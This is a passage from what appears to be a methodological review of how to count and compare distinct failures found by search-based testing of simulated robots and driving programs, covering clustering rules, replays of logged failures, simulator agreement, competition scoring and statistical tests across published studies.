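An estimate also covers only the failures that the search can reach. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about fuzzers, which cannot find bugs in code they cannot reach. If a tester never places the cup beyond 80 centimetres, no estimate from those rollouts will include the camera problem.

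The estimate also depends on the counting rule. In the traffic tests by Almanee and colleagues, the main search found an average of 386 unique collisions, at least 361 of which were the only collision in their group. Treated as counts from a single run, these averages give a Chao1 estimate of at least about 2,900 unique collisions. The formula doesn't strictly apply because the search was adaptive. But even with random sampling, a rule that puts nearly every collision in its own group would lead to an estimate of thousands more undiscovered collisions, however few defects the driving program has.

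## How the counting rule changes which search method wins

In the cup example, changing the linking distance alone changed which search method came out ahead. Published experiments contain similar reversals. Some of the clearest come from three simulated tasks that Biagiola and Tonella set up: parking a car (Parking), keeping a two-legged robot on its feet (Humanoid) and steering a car along a track (Driving). Other researchers later ran their own methods on these tasks, so we can compare several counting rules on the same problems.

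### Genetic search against hill climbing

Biagiola and Tonella compared ten methods. One generates scenarios at random. Another, which they call sampling, draws many random scenarios and runs the one that Indago's classifier rates most likely to fail. The other eight are versions of Indago. Four use hill climbing and four use a genetic search, a kind of evolutionary search. Some start from failures in the training log and others from random scenarios. Some also use saliency, meaning they change the parameters that most influence the classifier's prediction.

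Each method generated 100 scenarios per task, and Biagiola and Tonella repeated everything ten times, for 210,000 simulations in total. The table compares the versions of the genetic search and the hill climber that start from logged failures and use saliency. It lists coverage and entropy as percentages, first for groups of scenes and then for groups of trajectories.

| Task | Method | Failures | Scene coverage | Scene entropy | Trajectory coverage | Trajectory entropy |
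|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Genetic | 27 | 55 | 2 | 52 | 29 |
| Parking | Hill climbing | 13 | 100 | 93 | 66 | 59 |
| Humanoid | Genetic | 4 | 38 | 25 | 75 | 44 |
| Humanoid | Hill climbing | 3 | 57 | 56 | 80 | 54 |
| Driving | Genetic | 42 | 100 | 98 | 70 | 13 |
| Driving | Hill climbing | 11 | 100 | 84 | 100 | 87 |

In Parking, the genetic search found twice as many failures, but the hill climber scored higher on all four measures of variety. The large gap in scene coverage probably comes from a single group of scenes. Random generation found only about one failure per run and still averaged 55 per cent coverage, so one failure must have covered about half the groups. This supports the earlier inference that Parking had two groups, a number that Biagiola and Tonella do not report. If so, the hill climber reached both groups in every run, and the genetic search reached both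 in one run out of ten. The genetic search's entropy, 2.01 per cent, is what ten runs would average if that one run had 32 failures and one of them fell in the second group.

All four hill climbers had higher scene coverage in Parking (75 to 100 per cent) than any of the four genetic searches (50 to 60 per cent). This repeated pattern is harder to attribute to chance than a single lead of one group. Sampling found 13 failures, as many as the best hill climber, but all of them fell in one group in every run.

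In Driving, the ranking depends on whether the tester compares tracks or the cars' trajectories. The genetic search found almost four times as many failures as the hill climber. When Biagiola and Tonella grouped the tracks, both methods covered every group, and the genetic search spread its failures more evenly. When they grouped the trajectories, the hill climber scored 87 per cent on entropy and the genetic search 13 per cent. With two groups, an entropy of 13 per cent means that about 98 per cent of the failures are in the same one. So the genetic search produced varied tracks on which the car did nearly the same thing. This may be because a car that leaves the road at the first bend never reaches the later bends, which still count in the distance between scenes.

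Comparing all 45 pairs of the ten methods gives a rough idea of how common such reversals are. The table below shows, for each pair, whether the method with more failures also covered more groups, excluding ties.

| Task and grouping | Pairs without a tie | Pairs in which the method with fewer failures covered more groups |
|---|---|---|
| Parking, scenes | 39 | 22 (56%) |
| Parking, trajectories | 43 | 12 (28%) |
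| Driving, scenes | 40 | 3 (8%) |
| Driving, trajectories | 42 | 12 (29%) |

Many of these differences are small, so the gaps between the shares matter more than their exact values. The raw count predicted coverage less accurately than chance for scenes in Parking, but was nearly always right for scenes in Driving.

The choice of score also affects the headline figures. Biagiola and Tonella report that the hill climber's failures are 60 per cent more diverse by scene than those of the genetic search. That figure appears to be the average of the hill climber's leads on coverage (33 per cent) and entropy (87 per cent), each averaged over the three tasks. They also report that the hill climber's failures are 78 per cent more diverse than those from sampling, which matches its lead on coverage alone. On entropy, the hill climber scored more than three times as high as sampling.

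The counting rule also affects which baseline a new method should be tested against. Bartlett and colleagues later compared their extension of Indago with the genetic search, which they chose for its high failure rate, the highest in the original study, but they judged both tools by groups of trajectories. Their best versions found up to 83 per cent more unique failures in Driving and 40 per cent more in Parking. In the original study, the hill climber had already covered 43 per cent more trajectory groups than the genetic search in Driving and 27 per cent more in Parking. The two studies formed their groups from different failures, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the hill climber would have been a harder baseline to beat.

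### Failures that were already in the log

Biagiola and Tonella also reran failures from the training log without changing them. In Parking, this produced 31 failures, more than the genetic search (27) or the hill climber (13), and reached every group of scenes. Ranked by raw count or scene coverage, replaying the log would have come first or tied for first, although it involves no search.

In Driving, replaying the log produced 13 failures and the hill climber produced 11, and both methods covered all the groups. To check whether the two sets of failures differed, Biagiola and Tonella calculated the purity of each group, p² + (1 − p)², where p is one method's share of the failures in that group. Purity is 100 per cent when all the failures in a group come from one method and 50 per cent when each method contributes half. They take values above 50 per cent as a sign that the methods complement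 each other, but 50 per cent is the lowest possible value with two methods. For scenes in Driving, purity was 54 per cent, so the hill climber's failures fell into the same groups as those from replaying the log, in similar proportions. Much of the variety in the hill climber's failures in Driving may have come from its starting points.

On Humanoid, by contrast, the search found failures that replaying the log missed. Replaying the log produced about one failure and covered 35 per cent of the scene groups, while the hill climber covered all of them with three failures.

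Xu and colleagues went further and removed replays from the count. Their surrogate, DreamTest, is a world model, meaning a neural network that learns from the training log how the robot and its surroundings change from one moment to the next. It predicts several rollouts of a given scenario and uses them to estimate how likely the robot is to fail. The team compared DreamTest with five surrogates that predict the result directly from the scenario's parameters.

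Xu and colleagues combined the surrogates with three ways of choosing scenarios. Ranking scores 3,000 random scenarios and runs the highest-scoring ones. The genetic search and the hill climber both start from logged failures. They ran each method ten times with a budget of 50 rollouts. The results below average the scores of ten trained copies of each surrogate.

In Driving, the genetic search with DreamTest produced 36.8 failures on average, of which 33.0 were exact replays of logged ones. The remaining 3.8 new failures covered 1.1 groups of trajectories. Ranking with the same surrogate found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups. Ranking starts from fresh random scenarios, so it should produce few replays, and its raw count is probably close to 12.2. If so, the genetic search has about three times as many failures as ranking when replays are counted, even though ranking found about three times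 as many new ones.

Ranking takes the lead before the new failures are grouped, and grouping them widens that lead to more than four to one. The reversal therefore depends only on whether a search should get credit for a scenario that was already in the log, not on how similar two failures must be to count as one.

Starting from the log is not always a disadvantage. In Parking, DreamTest found 14.5 new failures with the hill climber, 10.1 with the genetic search and 6.6 with ranking. Driving may differ because its tracks have to satisfy more rules, such as not crossing themselves and having at least three bends, including a sharp one. Xu and colleagues report that the hill climber often failed to build a valid new track from a logged one, which is why it took much longer than ranking. Those failed attempts would also leave it with little to return except the logged track.

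### Changing the number of groups

The number of groups in k-means is part of the counting rule, just as a distance threshold is. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with every number of groups from 2 to 40, each time using the same groups for all methods. The table compares DreamTest with the other surrogates.

| How the method chooses scenarios | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
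|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Ahead almost throughout | Ahead almost throughout | Behind several others with few groups, ahead with many |
| Genetic search | Clearly ahead | Clearly ahead | Weaker than less accurate surrogates |
| Hill climbing (two surrogates only) | Well ahead | Close, with occasional changes of order | Close, with occasional changes of order |

The Parking results are convincing because no one could have produced them by choosing a convenient number of groups. On Driving, a paper that compared the surrogates at only one setting could have ranked them either way, depending on the setting.

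DreamTest's lead with many groups in Driving partly reflects how many failures it found, because a method can't cover more groups than it has failures. With ranking, the best of the other surrogates averaged 6.8 new failures, so it could cover at most 6.8 groups on average, compared with 12.2 for DreamTest. This limit hardly matters with two or three groups, because a few failures can cover them all. As the number of groups rises, the score depends more on the number of new failures, even if many of them are alike.

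A sweep therefore does not remove the need to decide how fine the groups should be. It shows whether that decision affects the ranking, which a single setting cannot do. (Xu and colleagues do not state how many groups they used for the figures of 1.1 and 4.8.)

### More failures, fewer groups

The reversals so far come from three tasks and closely related tools. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested different software and a different kind of method. For each scenario, SimFusion predicts whether a fast, simplified simulator and a slow, detailed one would agree on pass or fail. If so, it uses the fast one. The researchers compared SimFusion with using only one of the simulators and with a surrogate that replaces some of the detailed simulations with predictions.

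All the methods used the same genetic search and the same amount of time. Two scenarios tested Autoware Mini, a small version of the Autoware driving program. One involved emergency braking for a pedestrian, and the other involved another car cutting in. The third scenario tested the FrenetiX motion planner in a highway lane change. Sorokin and colleagues ran each method six times and checked all reported failures in the detailed simulator. They described each failure by features such as the smallest gap between vehicles and the hardest braking, then grouped the failures with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that better handles groups of different density.

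Each cell gives the average number of failures, then coverage, then entropy.

| Method | Emergency braking | Cut-in | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 / 23% / 64% | 0 / 0% / 0% | 6 / 22% / 31% |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 / 60% / 80% | 129 / 83% / 32% | 16 / 77% / 48% |
| Surrogate | 164 / 11% / 91% | 88 / 17% / 7% | 37 / 55% / 54% |
| SimFusion | 247 / 94% / 43% | 177 / 100% / 34% | 44 / 88% / 58% |

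In emergency braking, the surrogate method found more than twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone but covered less than a fifth as many groups. Of the four methods, it ranked second by number of failures, last by coverage and first by entropy. SimFusion ranked first by number of failures and coverage but last by entropy.

The surrogate reached 11 per cent of the groups but scored 91 per cent for entropy. If entropy is normalised over all groups, as Biagiola and Tonella define it, that is possible only with more than 40 billion groups. Sorokin and colleagues probably divided each method's entropy by the maximum for the groups it had reached. In that case, the surrogate scored 91 per cent because it spread its failures evenly over the few groups it found. If they had normalised over all groups, the surrogate would have scored below SimFusion as long as there were fewer than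 about 60 groups, and the detailed simulator alone would probably have come first.

Sorokin and colleagues conclude that SimFusion's failures are the most diverse overall, citing an average coverage of 94 per cent and an average entropy of 45 per cent. The coverage supports this, but average entropy over the three scenarios was higher for both the detailed simulator alone (53 per cent) and the surrogate (51 per cent). The conclusion is still reasonable, because coverage is the more useful measure for finding weaknesses to repair.

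The coverage figures may leave out the rarest failures, because HDBSCAN needs a minimum number of failures to form a group. That minimum was three for the two Autoware Mini scenarios and six for the lane change, where searching with the detailed simulator alone found only about 16 failures per run. Sorokin and colleagues do not say what they did with failures that fell outside every group.

### Comparisons in which the ranking stays the same

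Merging similar failures often doesn't change the ranking of search methods. In the cut-in scenario, the four methods rank in the same order by number of failures, coverage and entropy, with SimFusion first, the detailed simulator second, the surrogate third and the fast simulator last.

Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, found similar agreement when they tested Apollo with a pedestrian crossing the road. They gave a genetic search and random testing the same budget, with a limit of 200 rollouts for the genetic search. The genetic search found twice as many collisions as random testing, and its failing scenarios were also farther apart. The average distance between each failure's parameters and those of the other failures ranged from 4.1 to 4.7 for the genetic search and from 3.2 to 4.2 for random testing.

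Most genetic searches combine pairs of good scenarios, but Ebadi and colleagues left that step out and relied on random changes, which they applied with a probability of 95 per cent. This may have kept their search from settling on one kind of collision. The evidence for greater variety is fairly weak, though, because their distance measure includes the weather, the time of day and the colours of people and vehicles, and extreme values raise the average distance. Many of the collisions also did not happen again when they reran the same scenario.

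In a second experiment, Biagiola and Tonella trained new agents on easier versions of the three tasks, so that the training logs contained few failures that the finished agents would repeat. They ran the hill climber with two surrogates, the usual classifier and a regressor that predicts how close the agent came to failing. In Humanoid, the regressor led 12 to 3 in failures and 100 to 75 per cent in trajectory coverage. In Driving, it led 10 to 3 in failures and 100 to 80 per cent in coverage. Grouping by scene also put the regressor ahead in both tasks.

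The parking results were less clear. Both surrogates found three failures per run and covered 80 per cent of the trajectory groups. Entropy was slightly higher for the regressor on scenes (62 against 57 per cent) and for the classifier on trajectories (62 against 53 per cent). With so few failures, these differences may be due to chance.

Both counting rules are more likely to give the same winner when one method has found very few failures. A method with three failures can cover three groups at most, so it rarely overtakes one that found ten or twelve. The winner changes only when the method with fewer failures still has enough to cover more groups than its rival, as the hill climber did with 13 failures in Parking and 11 in Driving.

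Merging can also shrink a lead without reversing it. Counting bugs nearly eliminated AFLFast's large advantage over AFL in fuzzing, and counting patterns of events did the same to the advantage of Dynasto's genetic version. This matters to a tester deciding whether a slower or more complicated method is worth using.

### Evidence from robot arms

There seems to be no published case in which merging similar failures reverses the ranking of two search algorithms on a robot arm. Few researchers have made the comparison, so this is only weak evidence that such reversals are rare.

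The closest case concerns how the tester describes scenarios. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated surgical arm that withdraws a needle from an eye through a fixed entry point. They described the needle's starting position by two angles and the depth of insertion, instead of the x, y and z coordinates of its tip, and left out positions the arm cannot reach to avoid wasting rollouts on them.

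They sorted the failures into patterns by which safety rule the arm broke first and where the needle was beforehand. Random testing over angles and depth produced fewer failures than random testing over x, y and z, but it found more patterns, six in all. A genetic search over angles and depth found all seven patterns and also had the highest failure rate. So the counting rule changes which inputs work better for random testing, but the genetic search does best under either rule.

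Jiang and colleagues also divided the possible starting positions into a grid. They conclude that testing every cell does not reveal everything that can happen inside them. A method that covers the whole grid could therefore find fewer patterns than one that tests some cells repeatedly.

In the available results for robot arms with learned controllers, counting failures without regard to variety made some methods look better than they were but did not reverse the rankings. This happened with CMA-ES in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, and with genetic search in the box-stacking tests by Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues.

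### What predicts a fall in rank

Changing one part of the count while keeping the rest fixed helps identify the cause of a reversal. The published results allow four such comparisons, three of them from Driving.

| What changes | What stays the same | Who leads before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Replays no longer count | Surrogate, budget and definition of failure | Genetic search, then ranking |
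| Trajectories replace scenes | Failures, clustering procedure and entropy score | Genetic search, then hill climbing |
| Entropy replaces coverage (emergency braking) | Failures and groups | SimFusion, then the surrogate |
| Many groups replace few | Failures and clustering procedure | Other surrogates, then DreamTest |

These reversals call for different responses. A team looking for new weaknesses has good reason to remove replays and can treat the new order as a correction. The reversal between counting scenes and counting trajectories reflects a real difference in what the methods found, so the team has to decide whether it wants varied tracks or varied mistakes. In emergency braking, SimFusion would probably lose its lead on entropy under either definition, but the surrogate's first place seems to depend on how Sorokin and colleagues normalised the score. Where the number of groups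 changes the order, neither surrogate has clearly won.

The set of methods in a comparison also affects the scores. In Humanoid, the hill climber covered 57 per cent of the scene groups when Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failures of all ten methods, and 100 per cent when they grouped its failures only with replays from the log. The genetic search went from 38 to 92 per cent. The order of the two methods did not change, but a coverage of 100 per cent means little unless the reader knows which methods' failures were grouped.

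Some features of a search method suggest that it may fall in rank when the counting rule changes. One is starting from logged failures, but its effect depends on what the search does next. The table shows the Driving results for the versions of Indago without saliency.

| Search | Start | Failures | Trajectory coverage | Trajectory entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Random scenarios | 6 | 80% | 53% |
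| Genetic | Logged failures | 22 | 70% | 19% |
| Hill climbing | Random scenarios | 3 | 56% | 10% |
| Hill climbing | Logged failures | 4 | 95% | 77% |

When started from logged failures, the genetic search found many more failures but less variety, while the hill climber found only slightly more failures but much more variety. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that hill climbing preserves the differences between its starting points because it searches only near each one. The logged failures are varied because they come from different stages of the agent's training. A genetic search mixes its scenarios and keeps those with the highest predicted chance of failure, so separate searches can end in the same place.

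Always choosing the scenario most likely to fail is therefore a better warning sign than starting from the log. In tests by Bartlett and colleagues, one version of their tool picked the scenario with the highest predicted chance of failure at the end of each search. Another picked the best compromise between that chance and distance from earlier scenarios, and it gave the best results in most of their comparisons.

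A search that aims for variety may gain little when the count ignores variety. When Xu and colleagues ran Bartlett and colleagues' tool on Parking, it found 5.7 new failures, compared with 5.4 for a genetic search guided by one copy of Indago's classifier. That 6 per cent lead is much smaller than the 40 per cent lead Bartlett and colleagues report when counting groups of trajectories. The setups differ, but a smaller lead is to be expected when every new list of parameters counts as a new failure.

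An accurate surrogate might also make a search more repetitive, which Xu and colleagues suggest as an explanation for DreamTest's poor result with the genetic search in Driving. If the surrogate correctly identifies a dense region of failures around a logged track, nothing pushes the search out of that region. A less accurate surrogate gives noisier scores, which may move the search elsewhere.

Their own results only partly support this. The table lists the surrogates from most to least accurate on the Driving log. Accuracy here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a surrogate that ranks every failing scenario above every passing one and about 0.12 for random guessing.

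| Surrogate | Accuracy | New failures with genetic search | New failures with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 0.39 | 3.8 | 12.2 |
| Polynomial | 0.26 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Kriging (a Gaussian process) | 0.24 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Radial basis function network | 0.24 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Indago's classifier | 0.21 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Indago's regressor | 0.20 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

(The accuracy figures are for single surrogates and the failure counts for averages of ten.)

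The two least accurate surrogates found the most new failures with the genetic search, as the explanation predicts. But the three with middling accuracy found fewer than DreamTest, which is more accurate. Using ten copies of Indago's classifier instead of one also raised its new failures from 0.4 to 5.5, even though averaging several copies normally improves predictions. None of the differences between DreamTest and the other surrogates in the genetic-search column is statistically significant, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the surrogates are indistinguishable when logged failures dominate the search.

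The evidence that the search algorithm matters is stronger. DreamTest found about three times as many new failures in Driving with ranking as with the genetic search, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). If a seeded genetic search is far ahead on raw count, a tester should first check how many of its failures were already in the log.

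## Setting up a comparison that can be trusted

In Driving, removing replays of logged failures reversed a ranking before anyone had merged similar failures. A team comparing search methods therefore has to decide which failures are eligible before it decides how to group them, and it should make both decisions before it sees any results.

### Which failures are eligible

Xu and colleagues excluded only exact replays. A stricter rule adds the logged failures to the pooled clustering and credits a method only for groups without a logged failure. This can be too strict. In Biagiola and Tonella's Driving test, the logged failures already covered every group, so the hill climber would have scored zero, but the groups were too coarse to show whether the search had found anything new.

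All methods also need the same definition of failure. In *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang, Zhou and Chen compared five tools that look for failures of driving programs in the CARLA simulator, and found that the tools defined failure differently. DriveFuzz reports a car as stuck after 20 seconds, ScenarioFuzz after 30 and TM-Fuzzer after 60, so a 40-second wait is a failure for the first two but not for the third. The researchers replaced these definitions with one set of six detectors.

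Some recorded failures are not the tested car's fault. Yang and colleagues checked 100 violations that TM-Fuzzer had found in InterFuser, a learned driving program. They judged that the car had not caused 13 of them, including 12 of the 34 collisions. So a tool that fills the road with reckless drivers can raise its failure count without finding a weakness in the car.

The researchers then wrote filters that ignore, for example, collisions at the car's rear and lane departures shorter than five seconds. In a new run, the filters cut the reports from 36 to 16 and the false ones from 22 to 2. But the standard for a genuine failure had apparently changed between the two checks. The researchers accepted all 44 lane departures as genuine in the first check but rejected 12 of 14 in the second, probably because brief crossings no longer counted. A team should write down its standard before it starts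 checking.

If a robot's behaviour varies between rollouts, the tester should rerun each failing scenario. The rollout that first revealed the failure shouldn't count among the reruns, because the tester picked the scenario for that result. A robot that fails a scenario 80 per cent of the time has only a 33 per cent chance of failing all five reruns, but a 94 per cent chance of failing at least three. Requiring all five reruns to fail would therefore discard about two thirds of such scenarios, although an engineer would want to know about all of them.

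### Must a failure appear in more than one simulator?

A failure can also come from the simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, show a lane-keeping network driving the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stays in its lane in Udacity but leaves it in Donkey and BeamNG.

Their search method, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators and favours roads where the car does about equally badly in both. To check the results, the researchers sort the failing roads into a grid by number of bends and sharpest curvature, and take up to three from each cell. They run each selected road five times in a third simulator and call the failure valid only if the car fails every time.

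On average, 70 per cent of the failures MultiSim selected were valid, compared with 65 per cent for an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then combines the results, and 47 per cent for searches in one simulator. The single-simulator searches faced a harder check, because their failures had to recur in two new simulators, with ten reruns in all. Even so, a tester who works in one simulator can expect that many failures will not recur in another.

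Requiring simulators to agree also removes some real failures. BeamNG models how a car's body deforms, while Udacity and Donkey treat it as rigid. If a robot arm drops a cup only in the simulator with the most detailed contact model, the arm may well drop it on hardware. Two simulators can also share an error, as Udacity and Donkey might, because both are built on the Unity game engine. Reporting both the total number of failures and the number that recur in another simulator is safer, as is ranking methods by the recurring failures only when simulator errors are the main concern.

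### Where the searches start

Yang and colleagues generated four sets of 100 starting scenarios, two on each of two maps. They used the same procedure for every set and changed only the random seed. Each tool then ran for ten hours from each set. The researchers treated two violations as duplicates if they were of the same type and less than 30 metres and 10 seconds apart. The table gives the unique violations for InterFuser.

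| Tool | Town01, first set | Town01, second set | Town05, first set | Town05, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScenarioFuzz | 84 | 78 | 70 | 61 |
| DriveFuzz | 69 | 57 | 62 | 64 |
| TM-Fuzzer | 54 | 54 | 113 | 119 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36 | 32 | 62 | 64 |
| SAMOTA | 26 | 28 | 25 | 28 |

TM-Fuzzer is third or fourth-rate on neither map by accident of one set: it comes third twice in Town01 and first twice in Town05.

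Yang and colleagues attribute this to Town05's multi-lane roads. TM-Fuzzer adds vehicles near the tested car during the drive, and these roads give those vehicles more room to change lanes and overtake.

TM-Fuzzer leads ScenarioFuzz by 85 to 73 on average over the four sets, but that lead depends on the choice of maps. If there were a third map on which both tools scored as they did in Town01, ScenarioFuzz would lead by 76 to 75. Results for each map are therefore more useful than a single average.

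The evidence is weaker for differences between sets on the same map. In tests of LMDrive, another learned driving program, SAMOTA found 10 unique violations from one Town05 set and 50 from the other. The researchers attribute the gap to the starting scenarios, but each tool ran only once from each set, so the gap could also be due to chance.

How to divide a fixed number of runs depends on the question. If results vary between starting sets with variance s² and between runs from the same set with variance r², the average over D sets with R runs each has variance

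s²/D + r²/(D × R).

If the total number of runs is fixed, the best way to find out which method does better on average is to do one run from each of many starting sets. To find out whether the starting set causes a difference, the team needs several runs from each set.

Every method should also start from the same scenarios. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed how researchers evaluate fuzzers for ordinary software and tried to reproduce eight papers. In the published files for one of these, the new fuzzer had 58 starting inputs for an image-processing test and its rival had 39. The larger set alone reached 814 jumps between blocks of code, compared with 218 for the smaller. The fuzzer's developers said they had used the same inputs for all fuzzers in the actual experiment. Someone testing a robot can check whether one method has a head start by running each method's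 starting scenarios unchanged and counting the groups they reach.

### Map coverage and code coverage

Coverage of the map or of the program's code needs no rule for merging failures, so it could serve as a second metric. Yang and colleagues measured map coverage by placing a point every 5 metres along the roads and calculating the share of points the car visited. They conclude that map coverage complements the number of unique violations.

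Map coverage and the number of unique violations give different information. With InterFuser in Town01, TM-Fuzzer covered 97 per cent of the map, more than any other tool, but came third in unique violations. With LMDrive in Town05, DriveFuzz covered the least, 15 per cent, and also came third in unique violations. When the two measures agree, the counting rule is part of the reason. Violations more than 30 metres apart always count separately, so a car that cuts the corner at ten junctions adds ten unique violations, and a tool that sends the car to more junctions finds more.

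Code coverage barely differed between the tools. For InterFuser it ranged from 32.40 to 32.45 per cent, a difference of fewer than ten lines. A learned driving program runs much the same code whatever its input, because its behaviour depends on the numbers inside the network. Autoware has separate modules and more conventional code, but its coverage still ranged only from 13.35 to 14.30 per cent. Most of that difference came from code that monitors the computer's resources.

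### Scoring a method on its own objective

A search has an advantage if it optimises the measure used to score it. MemLock, one of the fuzzers that Schloegel and colleagues re-examined, favours inputs that make a program use more memory, including those that cause long chains of function calls. By AFL's rule for counting unique crashes, MemLock found many more than AFL. But when the reviewers traced the crashes in three programs to their underlying bugs, MemLock had found three bugs and AFL four. They suspect that MemLock's preference for long call chains produced more "unique" crashes per bug.

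Another fuzzer, EcoFuzz, is designed to find many paths through a program with few tests, and it did best on that measure in its developers' paper. The reviewers instead measured how many branches of code each fuzzer reached over time, and EcoFuzz did worse than the older AFL on all three programs they tested.

INDAGO-Nexus, Bartlett and colleagues' extension of Indago, partly avoids this problem because the search rewards distance between scenes, while the score counts groups of trajectories. In Parking, the original Indago found more failures (a median of 14.5 against 10), but INDAGO-Nexus reached more groups of trajectories (7 against 5). Each figure comes from 50 runs.

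Entropy across groups of scenes is much closer than trajectory entropy to what the search optimises. In Parking, INDAGO-Nexus raised median scene entropy from 0 to 64 per cent but trajectory entropy only from 49 to 62 per cent. The gain in trajectory entropy is better evidence of varied failures.

Even the trajectory measure isn't fully independent of the search. A Parking trajectory begins at the car's starting position, which is one of the scene's parameters. A search that spreads out the starting positions therefore spreads out the trajectories, even if the car always makes the same mistake. In Driving, the recorded positions follow the track, so varied tracks have a similar effect.

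The Driving results suggest that this overlap doesn't explain everything. INDAGO-Nexus had slightly lower scene entropy than Indago (57 against 62 per cent) but about twice the trajectory entropy (72 against 34). A more independent check would use information the search didn't use, such as cause labels or the car's position relative to its target slot. MultiSim's check in a third simulator follows the same principle, since its search optimises agreement between the other two.

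### Runs as the unit of evidence

Failures from one run are not independent, because the search uses earlier results to choose later scenarios. Suppose a tester runs a method five times and finds 40 failures each time. In four runs every failure is a slip, and in the fifth every failure is a shelf collision. Collisions make up 20 per cent of the 200 failures, and treating the failures as independent gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. But all the collisions come from one run, and another five runs might contain none. The tester should calculate one score for each run and compare the methods on those scores.

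A few runs are not enough, however clear the result looks. The Mann-Whitney test, a common choice, compares methods by the ranks of their runs. With three runs each, there are 20 ways to divide the six results between two methods, and two of them are completely one-sided, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1 even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With five runs each, the minimum is 0.008, which also requires a completely one-sided result. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs.

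Many researchers don't follow such advice. In 2018, Klees and colleagues recommended repeated runs and statistical tests for fuzzing experiments. Schloegel and colleagues examined 150 fuzzing papers from leading security and software engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023 and found that 63 per cent used no statistical test, 55 per cent used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment, and 73 per cent gave no measure of uncertainty. One in five left out a relevant competing method. These papers concern ordinary software. Robot simulations usually take longer, which makes it more tempting to stop after a few runs.

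A permutation test suits distinct-failure counts well. The tester shuffles the method names among the runs many times and checks how often the difference in counts after shuffling is at least as large as the real one. Pooled clustering causes no problem for the test, because the groups don't depend on which method found which failure. If the runs began from different starting sets, the tester should shuffle names only among runs from the same set.

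With five methods, there are ten pairs to compare. If the methods are equally good and the tester accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a false difference in each pair, the risk of finding at least one could approach 40 per cent. Schloegel and colleagues advise testing first for any difference among all the methods, then comparing pairs with a correction for the number of comparisons.

K-means picks its starting centres at random, so a run's score can change each time its results are clustered. The tester can repeat the clustering, say, 20 times and average each run's score over the repeats. The repeats don't increase the sample size, so ten runs clustered 20 times still count as ten runs.

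The ranking can also change during a run. For InterFuser, ScenarioFuzz led TM-Fuzzer after five hours with an average of 61 unique violations to 58.5, but after ten hours TM-Fuzzer led by 85 to 73. Such a change is visible in a plot of distinct failures against budget but not in a final total. The tester should group the failures once, using all of them, and keep those groups for every point on the plot. Otherwise new failures can merge earlier groups and lower the count.

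When people label the failures, the budget should include their time. Suppose one method finds 60 failures in ten hours and another finds 600, and each failure takes two minutes to label. Labelling takes two hours for the first method and 20 for the second. If the team has 12 hours for both steps, the second method can search for only four hours, because labelling the 240 failures it finds takes the other eight. A team that values computer time and staff time differently can report them separately. It can also label an equal random sample from each method, or use rarefaction if the samples are unequal.

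### What a competition rewards

Competition organizers have to decide how to score entries before they arrive. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which five tools had to pick the roads on which a simulated self-driving car would fail. The tools chose from existing tests instead of generating new ones.

The organisers counted failing tests without merging similar ones. They calculated the simulation time per failing test and the share of selected tests that failed. The tool ITS4SDC did best on both measures. On average, 80 per cent of its selected tests failed, compared with 38 per cent for random selection. Another copy of a known failure improves a tool's scores as much as a new kind of failure does, if the two take equally long to simulate.

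Diversity, a separate measure, showed no clear difference between the tools. Birchler and colleagues describe it as the average curvature of the selected roads, so fifty copies of one winding road would score the same as a single copy, and higher than a varied set of gentler roads. However, one tool sometimes selected a single road and had a minimum score of exactly 0, which suggests that the software may measure spread instead. Birchler and colleagues call their measures "rather simple" and plan to add others.

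Replacing these scores with a count of distinct failures would reward variety, but entrants would design their tools around the announced rule. The organisers hid the scoring test suites from entrants. They could also hide a second counting rule and check whether the winner still leads under it.

### One rule or a range of rules

A team can fix one counting rule before the tests or report results over a range of rules. The main reason to fix one is to stop researchers from choosing the rule that favours their own method. In the cup example, method B's developers could choose a linking distance of 3 centimetres and win by 5 failures to 3, while method A's developers could choose 10 centimetres and win by 3 to 2. Either distance sounds reasonable on its own. A fixed rule also gives the team a single result to test statistically.

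A threshold chosen early can still be wrong. A team can improve its choice with pilot runs or hand-built examples, as Humeniuk and colleagues did for their highway crashes, but the examples may not resemble the failures the searches later find. Readers also can't tell from a single result whether a slightly different threshold would reverse it.

Reporting a range of results gives that warning and also serves readers who want finer or coarser groups. Xu and colleagues did this for their surrogates by varying the number of clusters. The results are hard to summarise, though, because the share of thresholds at which a method leads depends on how the thresholds are spaced. Between 0.1 and 40 centimetres, B leads at about 15 per cent of thresholds if they are equally spaced, but at 57 per cent if each is a fixed multiple of the one before. "Ahead at most thresholds" therefore means little, and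 it is better to state the thresholds at which the order changes.

The two policies work well together. The team names one main rule in advance and bases its conclusion on it, then reports where the ranking changes over a range also chosen in advance. To claim that a method leads somewhere in that range, the team can adapt the permutation test by recording the largest lead at any threshold in each shuffle, which corrects for the number of rules tried.

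The template below does this for an imaginary test of the cup-moving arm.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find separate weaknesses to repair |
| Eligible failures | Cup not on the shelf after 15 seconds; at least 3 failures in 5 reruns; no replays from the log |
| Starting scenarios | The same for every method; 10 sets of 100; number of groups they reach before any search |
| Main rule, with the date of the decision | Distance between starting positions; link failures up to 6 cm apart; pool all methods; count isolated failures |
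| Range of rules | Linking distances from 1 to 30 cm |
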